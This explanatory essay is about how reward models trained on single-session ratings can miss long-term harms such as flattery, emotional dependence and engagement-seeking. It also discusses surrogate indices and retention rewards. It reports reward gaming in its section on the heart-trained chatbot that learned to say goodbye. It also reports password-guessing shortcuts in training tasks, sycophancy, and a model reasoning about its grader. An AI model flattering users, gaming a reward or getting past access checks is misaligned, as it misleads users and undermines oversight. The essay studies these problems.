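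One simulated researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr Chen but on computational methods when writing with Dr Park. In a third of the histories, the user's preference about the same person, place or object reverses between sessions. Kim and colleagues tested ten models, and none exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall, meaning that at least half of what each model inferred was wrong or irrelevant and that it missed at least 35% of what the user wanted. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may do much better.

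CUPID tests whether a model detects and remembers a simulated user's preferences. A language model scripted each change in those preferences before the conversations took place, so the assistant's replies can't bore the user, persuade them or make them attached. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how people's judgements change with use.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Some of these users reveal a preference only gradually, by describing experiences over several sessions. Models did worse when users expressed preferences indirectly and when the history contained more unrelated conversation. An assistant needs to remember such preferences to serve someone well for months. But a model could get a perfect score by remembering that a user loves compliments, because the benchmark does not measure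 whether the compliments are good for them.

### Which reply deserves the credit?

Suppose a developer has good data from real people. One person receives 15 replies in each of 20 sessions over a month, then reports feeling less satisfied with their friends. The reward model needs a score for each of the 300 replies, but the survey gives only one number for all of them.

Long-term outcomes are much better for comparing whole models than for scoring individual replies. Suppose a user receives 300 replies, each flattering reply lowers satisfaction by a thousandth of a standard deviation, and the effects add up. An experiment would need almost 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one reply. A model that flattered the user in all 300 replies would lower satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, and an experiment would have the same chance of detecting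 that with about 175 people in each group.

Averaging over many users' histories does not solve the problem by itself. Lonely people may receive more sympathetic replies and are more likely to be lonely a month later, so a simple average would make it look as if the sympathy caused the loneliness. Varying the replies at random would remove this error, but detecting small effects would again require a huge number of people.

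Engineers face the same problem with recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper on work at Pinterest, notes that it is hard to know exactly what made a user come back. Liu and Xue (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, treat a user's return as a judgement of the whole previous session and train a model to divide the credit among the recommended items. This gives every item a score, but the scores depend on the model's assumptions about how to divide the credit.

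RLHS, the method that trains on simulated outcomes, avoids waiting for real ones but relies on the simulator. Another approach, from economics, uses real long-term outcomes from the past to predict future ones.

### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later one. A surrogate index combines several early signals into a prediction of the long-term outcome:

index(S, X) = average of Y among people with early signals S and background X

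Y is the long-term outcome, such as satisfaction after six months. S might include first-week ratings and days of use. X contains facts known before the experiment, such as age.

To use this method, the developer first fits a formula that predicts Y from the early signals S, using older data in which both are known. The developer then runs a short experiment that compares a new version of the assistant with the old one and records only S. Finally, the developer puts these new values of S into the formula and compares the average predictions for the two versions.

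Suppose the older data give this formula:

satisfaction after six months = 30 + 0.4 × first-week rating + 2 × days of use in the first week

If the new version raises first-week ratings by 5 points and use by half a day, the predicted gain after six months is 2 + 1 = 3 points. Without waiting six months, the developer can choose the version with the highest predicted gain or use the prediction as a reward in training.

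*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the standard method. First, the groups in the new, short experiment must have no hidden differences, which random assignment normally ensures. Second, the relationship between early signals and the long-term outcome must be the same in the older data and the experiment. The third and most important assumption is surrogacy: once we know someone's early signals and background, knowing which version they used must not help predict their long-term outcome. The new version can therefore affect the outcome only through the early signals.

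Surrogacy would probably fail in a case like the three-week flattery study, where the sycophantic AI raised ratings but not social satisfaction. An index built on those ratings would miss any harm that did not appear in them. More early signals might help, but only if they captured the change that led to the harm.

Another difficulty, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, is that a permanent change to an assistant continues to affect people after the short experiment ends, which violates the classical surrogacy assumption. If the change makes the assistant flatter users, the first week may produce the expected ratings, but users then receive 25 more weeks of flattery.

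Hidden causes can also mislead the formula. People with plenty of free time may use an assistant often in the first week and still be using it six months later, but getting a busy person to use it more in the first week won't necessarily keep them for six months. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. In the worst case, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

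### How well do early signals predict later ones?

Early signals have a better record than these objections might suggest. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions from an index based on the first 14 days agreed with results at day 63 about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial at day 63. Much of the 95% agreement probably came from changes with no clear effect at either point.

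*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. But revenue is easier to predict than loneliness or regret, because early payments are part of the total.

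The experts in the workshop agreed that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and long term, and that reversals are overrepresented in published examples because they make better stories. They often found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measure. But the size of an effect can change a lot. On social media, a change in the ranking of posts takes about a month to reach half its long-term effect on the number of daily visitors.

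Reversals are more common when a company changes the quality or relevance of what people see. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook showed people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook used fewer quality measures in its rankings, including those against clickbait | Impressions were about 0.4% higher after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
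| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

Flattery may belong in this category because it can make replies more pleasant but worse. But the examples depend on users eventually reacting to poor quality. If users never notice that a flattering AI gives worse advice, the early and late results could both be good.

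The experts prefer to learn a surrogate index from past experiments, which show what happened when a company changed an early signal. But this requires at least as many long experiments as the index has signals, and few companies have enough. Companies also tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have less data about how harm develops. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if it only serves to check an index.

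### When training exploits the prediction

An index can stop predicting well once a company starts to optimise it. One expert described how this might happen with notifications. In past experiments, people who were active on day 7 may have tended to be active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without making anyone more interested in the product.

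Meta trained a chatbot on hearts, which it calls Love reactions. Meta AI users give them to only about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because it predicted retention. A 10-percentage-point higher proportion of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

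The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been directly optimised for them. The model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. The researchers then used the model to train new versions of Llama 3, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%.

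The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The word appeared in 0.7% of replies from the original model and 2.8% of those from the most heavily trained one. In one conversation, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye while the user typed gibberish.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted that people would return, but training on them produced a chatbot that sometimes ended conversations too early. The live test measured hearts, so it does not show whether the new versions brought more people back. The researchers considered using retention itself, but they warn that signals so far in the future are much harder to model.

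### Engagement and what people want

Some recommender systems already learn directly from return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes one that uses reinforcement learning to minimise the total time before users come back. The system increased retention and daily use when deployed on a short-video platform.

More use does not always mean people are better off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a website to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may love crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, the host could safely refill it.

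Their model divides a person into two parts. An impulsive part takes the next item whenever it is tempting. A thoughtful part decides whether to visit at all, taking into account that the impulsive part may keep them there too long. The model gives two formulas:

average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the value of an item while the person still wants to continue, and W is the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item, the person still wants more with probability q. An item tempts them to take another, whether or not they want more, with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The first part of each formula covers the time when the person wants to be there, and the second covers the time when only temptation keeps them there.

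Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the person wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more tempting but no better.

| Chance that an item tempts them to continue (p) | Average number of items | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (they stop visiting) | 0 |

A company that measures only how many items a person consumes sees steady improvement until the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company sincerely wants to help its users, so greed doesn't explain the failure. Better content can also lengthen visits, so the company can't tell from the length of a visit whether its content has improved.

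An assistant could make people want to keep using it by ending every reply with an enticing question. OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT's goals says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. That avoids the most obvious form of the problem, but OpenAI also treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

### The case for rewarding return visits

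In the two-part model, the thoughtful part decides whether to visit, so coming back is a better sign of value than staying for a long time. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea and argues that people keep returning to a platform over the long run if it is useful to them, while the pull of merely tempting content soon fades.

Their model allows for some impulsive returns. Every past session adds two amounts to the rate at which someone visits:

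visit rate at time t = μ + Σ [a₁β₁ × exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + a₂β₂ × exp(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum covers all past sessions, t′ is the time of each one, and μ is the person's basic rate of visiting. The first term in the brackets represents temptation and the second usefulness. a₁ and a₂ set how many extra visits each produces, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so temptation fades faster. If the effect of temptation halves every day and the effect of usefulness halves every two weeks, less than 1% of the first remains after a week, compared with 71% of the second. If the assumption is true, the timing of visits can therefore show which sessions were useful.

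Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, an undated company blog post, argues that users of AI companions and interactive fiction care whether a character stays consistent, whether the story moves forward and whether it delivers what it promised. These users don't judge replies separately, and they show what they value by coming back the next day. A comparison of two replies can't capture most of these qualities. The company reports that models that won such comparisons often did no better than average at keeping users.

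Kaon added reading time, continued conversation and return visits to its training reward. Reading time counts only if the reply passes a separate quality test, which is meant to stop the model from padding its replies. When a conversation fails, Kaon assigns most of the penalty to turns where the story or character became inconsistent, rather than to every turn before the user left. Kaon reports that one experiment raised the share of new users who were still active after seven days by 14.6%, give or take 3.9%. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these figures.

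### Why return visits are not enough

Return visits measure liking and wanting together. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may come back out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives. Kaon's results could reflect either a better story or a stronger compulsion, since both would increase retention.

Agarwal and colleagues' method can separate usefulness from temptation only if temptation fades quickly. They tested it on synthetic data in which temptation did fade quickly, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addiction. The method would classify an attachment that lasted for months as usefulness. The British trial found some weak evidence of wanting that grew as liking fell, and people in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o returned more often to the version the company later withdrew.

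Retention can also fall because an assistant has succeeded. If an assistant teaches someone to write difficult emails on their own, they may need it less the following month. A good language tutor or therapy chatbot should eventually lose some of its users. Rewarding return visits would favour an assistant that writes every email for people, which gives them a reason to come back.

Developers could make retention data more informative by asking people why they returned or left. They could also pause access for a few days and ask whether people missed the product because it was useful or because they felt uncomfortable without it. The answers would still depend on how well people understand their own reasons.

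### Long-term measures as constraints

Mitchell and colleagues propose feeding measures of users' wellbeing, skills and behaviour into training, either as a reward or as "enforceable constraints". A reward encourages the model to push a measure as high as possible. A constraint lets it pursue another goal, such as helpfulness, as long as the measure stays within a limit:

maximise: average reward, subject to: long-term harm ≤ limit

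In the three-week flattery study, for example, average social satisfaction was 0.19 points lower with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. If a developer allowed a fall of at most 0.1 points, the sycophantic AI would fail, however high its ratings were. The neutral AI would pass but gain nothing from raising social satisfaction further, so training would be less likely to exploit errors in the measure. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which hearts would count only if the reply was also very helpful.

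A developer could apply such a limit before release by comparing whole models in a month-long trial, without working out which reply caused the harm. But the trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations. With a smaller trial, the developer could miss the harm and approve the model.

Applying the limit during training requires a faster measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest estimating users' psychological state from what they write and tracking it across sessions. For example, ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks may indicate a serious problem. A system that counts only words or turns would not detect this difference.

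Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates can be unreliable, because people may be unwell without mentioning it. Training could make this worse, because an assistant penalised whenever users express loneliness might learn to change the subject. The measure would then improve while the users stayed lonely. Regular surveys outside the conversation would help detect this. The researchers also recommend technical privacy protections and consent that people can revise during a study, because the monitoring would require companies to analyse very personal conversations. Their paper is a proposal, and they have not trained a model this way.

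## How much does the gap matter for reward modelling?

Following users for months is slow and intrusive, so a developer would first want to know how badly single-session ratings distort a reward model. In the British trial of sociable AI, the sociable models' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4 over four weeks, which allows a rough estimate.

### From rating points to training

Converting points on a rating scale into rewards requires assumptions. Suppose that 20 points equal one unit of log-odds, the unit of reward in the Bradley-Terry model. This scale factor is invented for illustration. Suppose also that the lead applies to two replies to the same prompt, one warmer than the other.

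| | First session | Twentieth session |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the warmer reply | 11 points | 4 points |
| Difference in reward | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Raters who prefer the warmer reply | 63% | 55% |
| Training multiplies its odds by, β = 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| β = 0.1 | 245 | 7 |

The bottom row comes from exp(0.55/0.1) and exp(0.2/0.1). At β = 0.1, a fall of 8 percentage points in raters' preference reduces the effect of training by a factor of 33.

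The effect of the gap depends on how often the model wrote the warmer reply before training. If it was equally likely to write either reply, it will write the warmer one more than 99% of the time after training on first-session ratings and 88% of the time after training on later ones. If it originally wrote one warm reply for every 100 plain ones, the figures are 71% and 7%. Inflated first-session ratings therefore matter most for behaviour the model rarely showed before training.

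A different scale factor would change these numbers a lot. In PRISM-X, the personalised model's ratings were 5.8 points higher than the generic model's, and its odds of first place were 1.7 times as high. That is a ratio of about 11 points per unit of log-odds. With 10 points per unit, the leads in the British trial would correspond to preferences of 75% and 60%, and the multipliers at β = 0.1 would be about 60,000 and 55. But PRISM-X participants compared models side by side, whereas each British participant used only one, so the conversion may not apply to the British trial.

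Which question raters answer can matter more than when they answer it. British participants rated the sociable models only 0.2 points more helpful than the distant ones, and the difference stayed stable all month. With the original scale factor and β = 0.1, training on helpfulness would multiply the odds of the warmer reply by only 1.1, whichever week the ratings came from. Asking about helpfulness would not solve the problem of flattery, because participants in the three-week flattery study also rated the sycophantic AI more helpful.

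### When does the winning reply change?

If two replies differ only in warmth, the warmer one wins by either 11 points or 4. The ranking reverses only when warmth has to be traded off against something else.

Suppose the plainer reply is more accurate, and raters value the extra accuracy at 6 points. On first-session ratings, the warmer reply is still 5 points ahead, and 56% of raters prefer it. By the twentieth session, it is 2 points behind, and 48% prefer it. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, training at β = 0.1 would make it write the warmer one 92% of the time with the early ratings and 27% with the later ones. The scale factor affects these percentages but not which reply is rated higher.

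The winner changes between the two times when the plainer reply's advantage in accuracy is between 4 and 11 points. Below that range, the warmer reply wins at both times, and above it, the plainer reply does. If this advantage were normally distributed across prompts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 21% of prompts would fall in the range. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 13% would. The trial did not measure this distribution, but the example suggests that a developer could get most comparisons right and still choose the wrong reply fairly often.

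### Which rewards are most exposed?

Developers use preferences mainly where they lack a better test. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training (the training that turns a language model into an assistant), Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems about a goldfish. The table sorts four kinds of reward by how much a judgement made in one sitting is likely to miss.

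| What the reward is for | What a rater can miss in one sitting | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks, such as code and mathematics | Little, if the automatic check is sound | Low |
| Practical help, such as editing or planning a trip | Whether the user loses a skill or stops asking other people | Low to moderate |
| Advice with delayed results, such as a purchase or a tax question | Whether the advice was right | High, but hindsight can correct it when the outcome is visible |
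| Manner and emotional support | Habituation, attachment and effects on other relationships | High, and the AI may influence later ratings too |

For checkable tasks, developers often don't need a human opinion. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Developers can also ask a model to describe the ocean with and without an instruction to use only lower-case letters, then use a program to check which reply is all in lower case. In such narrow areas, these pairs can work better than human judgements of quality.

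Automatic checks have faults of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes training tasks that showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. These tasks rewarded it for guessing common passwords. Anthropic audited its computer-use environments and found that about half encouraged or allowed such shortcuts. Longer contact with users would do little to fix this, since the fault was in the tasks themselves.

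The gap matters less for practical help because people usually know what they want from it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives the examples of buying groceries, planning travel and solving mathematics homework. People can weigh price against quality, or time against comfort, so a single score is a reasonable summary of what they value.

These categories overlap within a single reply. An assistant can fix a bug correctly while telling the user that their design is brilliant. The compliment doesn't affect the reward if an automatic test supplies all of it, but if a human also chooses between two working solutions, the compliment can decide which one they pick, because tone, length and format all influence that choice.

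### What do laboratories train on now?

Human preferences still play some part in training, but laboratories do not disclose how large it is. Anthropic says it trains Claude to follow the values in its "constitution", a set of written principles. It also hires workers through data companies for tasks that include "preference selection". The card's short account of training leaves out how many of these choices workers make, how Anthropic uses them and how much weight they have compared with written principles and automatic checks.

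OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers and to follow the company's guidelines and policies. Its training section does not mention human preference data, but the section is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using such data. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 used people's clicks as one of its reward signals.

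It is hard to say how much the gap matters without knowing how the reward signals are weighted. Suppose a preference score supplies a fifth of the total reward, and the other signals score the warmer and plainer replies equally. At β = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of the warmer reply by 3.0 with first-session ratings and 1.5 with later ones, instead of 245 and 7. If another signal penalised excessive warmth, the effect could disappear. An outsider who knows only that a company uses some preference data can't distinguish these cases.

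Rubrics, lists of criteria for grading a reply, are easier to find in the documents on testing than in those on training. Anthropic grades its longer safety conversations against a rubric for each area of risk, but in its account of training it does not say how much of the reward comes from similar rubrics.

Lambert calls preference data the most opaque part of post-training. Contracts with data companies often prevent developers from releasing what they buy. Outsiders usually don't see the instructions given to raters, so they can't check whether a finished model reflects them. He also reports that Arena, a company known for side-by-side votes on AI replies, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses. Quick human comparisons evidently remain valuable for evaluating models, even where developers no longer train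 on them directly.

### Which tests cover emotional reliance?

OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance with its 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. A language model judges whether each reply in a set of difficult conversations breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August version to 97.6% for the October one. It built the test around cases that its models handled badly, so the August figure does not mean that half of ordinary replies encouraged dependence.

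OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard pre-release safety checks with GPT-5.1. The Astra card also includes it among six tests for users under 18, and reports an improvement over the previous model. The model should not present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, or encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. For difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tests a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations and could in principle detect a pattern that no single session reveals.

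Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has no separate section on emotional reliance, but some of its tests cover related behaviour. In about 4,100 sessions, one AI model probed Claude in simulated situations and another scored the results for sycophancy, support for the user's independence and "character drift", the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions. Anthropic admits that its tests cover long interactions less well. A review of conversations about disordered eating also found that the model was less likely than its predecessor to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant. A separate Anthropic post on users' wellbeing focuses on sycophancy and on suicide and self-harm.

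All these tests examine what the AI writes. A model can pass them while its users become more dependent, because the graders see simulated or selected conversations and don't follow individual users over months.

Estimates of how many users are affected come closer to measuring the outcome. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of emotional dependence, or 1.2 million people out of roughly 800 million. Platformer quotes OpenAI's more cautious wording, "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". A weekly percentage also can't show whether the same people remain attached, or whether ChatGPT caused the attachment.

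### Do written principles avoid the problem?

Written principles remove one source of error, which is the grader's enjoyment of flattery. A grader can apply a rule against excessive praise regardless of how much they liked the reply. A developer can also apply the rule to replies for people who have come to want more flattery. Anyone can read a published principle and object to it, which is much harder with a preference inferred from a million clicks.

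But someone has to decide which behaviour to forbid, and that often requires guessing its long-term effects. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update as a whole. The clinicians' judgement is probably better than that of a rater who has spent two minutes with a reply. However, their experience comes mostly from relationships between people, and few studies have followed AI users long enough to test their predictions.

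The British trial, in which sociable models increased attachment without measurable harm, shows how difficult the guess can be. One expert might forbid that much warmth because of the attachment, while another might allow it because nobody seemed worse off. The trial can't show which of them would be right after a year.

Rules also have to balance desirable qualities against each other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than the model before it but slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Fable 5.1 was also less sycophantic than earlier models, but it scored worse on warmth than Mythos 5. An instruction to be both warm and accurate does not specify whether a 6-point gain in accuracy justifies a colder reply. The grader still has to choose, and if it is a language model trained on people's first impressions, it may make the same choice they would.

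Written principles replace many raters' immediate reactions with the predictions of a smaller group of experts. This is an improvement when the experts know something that raters don't, such as how to respond to someone who may be suicidal. The improvement is less clear for everyday warmth, where nobody has good evidence about how a year's use affects people.

### The case for longer data

Rules and tests can only deal with problems that someone has thought of, and OpenAI created its test for emotional reliance only after concerns about attachment had emerged. Someone reading the transcripts from the three-week flattery study would also have been unlikely to notice the lower social satisfaction that showed up in the surveys.

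Longer-term data can also correct how a reward model weighs qualities against each other. If accuracy is worth 6 points, a developer needs to know whether warmth is worth 11 or 4 in the long term, and written principles don't specify that number.

Cost is a poor excuse for large companies not to collect long-term preference data. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says that developers throw away much of the first batches. A contract of that size is several times what it would cost to pay a group as large as the British trial's to complete and rate one session a week for six months.

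A more serious objection is that long trials may be too slow. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and added two more models to it 19 days later. A six-month trial might finish after most users had moved to a newer model. Its results would still be useful if they concerned a general trait, such as flattery or claims of human experience, but less so if they depended on one model's style. Later ratings may also reflect preferences that the AI created, so long-term data would need to include measures of users' lives outside the conversation.

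### The case for rules and targeted tests

Supporters of rules can accept that first impressions are unreliable and still doubt that developers should train on later ones. A trial only has to show once that a kind of behaviour is harmful. The developer can then write a rule against it, test each new model within days and block any release that fails. The developer doesn't have to work out which of 300 replies made someone lonelier, and can also forbid manipulation that users would approve of.

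The evidence also suggests that the problem is small. Training on PRISM ratings made models only slightly more sycophantic, and raters mostly rewarded specific detail and length. A developer could keep the useful part of this signal and penalize flattery. If most of the remaining reward came from automatic checks, the gap between early and late preferences could affect the model only a little.

This case depends on whether the tests predict what happens to users. OpenAI's emotional reliance score nearly doubled between August and October 2025, but the published results do not show whether users became less reliant. Models may also learn to satisfy the grader. Anthropic found that in about 5% of training episodes on alignment and related behaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned how its work might be graded, though the task had not mentioned a grader. This does not mean that the model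 cheated, but Anthropic considers such awareness more concerning in this kind of training than in ordinary tasks because it could undermine oversight.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that early and late preferences are both the wrong thing to aim for. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a choice between two replies is evidence about those values and reasons. A developer who treats the choice itself as the goal has to decide which month's preference is the real one, and there may be no good answer.

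They first consider a more modest solution, satisfying the preferences a person would have if better informed. This works for the student who bought a laptop with a poor battery, because learning about the battery corrects a mistake. It doesn't work for someone whose values have changed after a year with an AI companion, since the new preference need not be better informed than the old one. Adding together the wishes of a person's past, present and future selves requires a weight for each self, and it ignores that these selves belong to one continuous life.

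Instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, they describe the ideal of a good assistant, who:

- stays uncertain about what the person wants and is careful about carrying a preference from one situation to another;
- helps with a hard choice by informing the person, without pretending to know which option is best;
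- gives the person's values priority over an immediate request where the two conflict;
- lets those values grow and change without manipulating them;
- respects other people, and refuses to help harm them.

Human judgements would still be useful as data about these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works this way to some extent, despite how its developers describe it. When raters decide which reply is more helpful or truthful, they are judging how well each reply meets a standard, and they often aren't the people who will use the assistant. Anthropic's aim of training Claude to follow a constitution is close to this view, and the paper describes earlier versions of that method as a step in the right direction.

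PRISM-X gives the argument some support, because people's written wishes for AI stayed fairly stable, while they still rated sycophantic replies more highly. If people's standards are steadier and more considered than their reactions to individual replies, developers have a reason to train on those standards.

The main difficulty is deciding what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society should settle this collectively, but people disagree about how much comfort a friendlier AI should give someone lonely. The ideal Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose also requires separating legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones, and they accept that it isn't obvious how to do this. A rater could answer a better question, such as "Which reply would a good assistant give to someone who comes back every evening?" But to answer it well, the rater would need to know how a year of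 such replies affects people.
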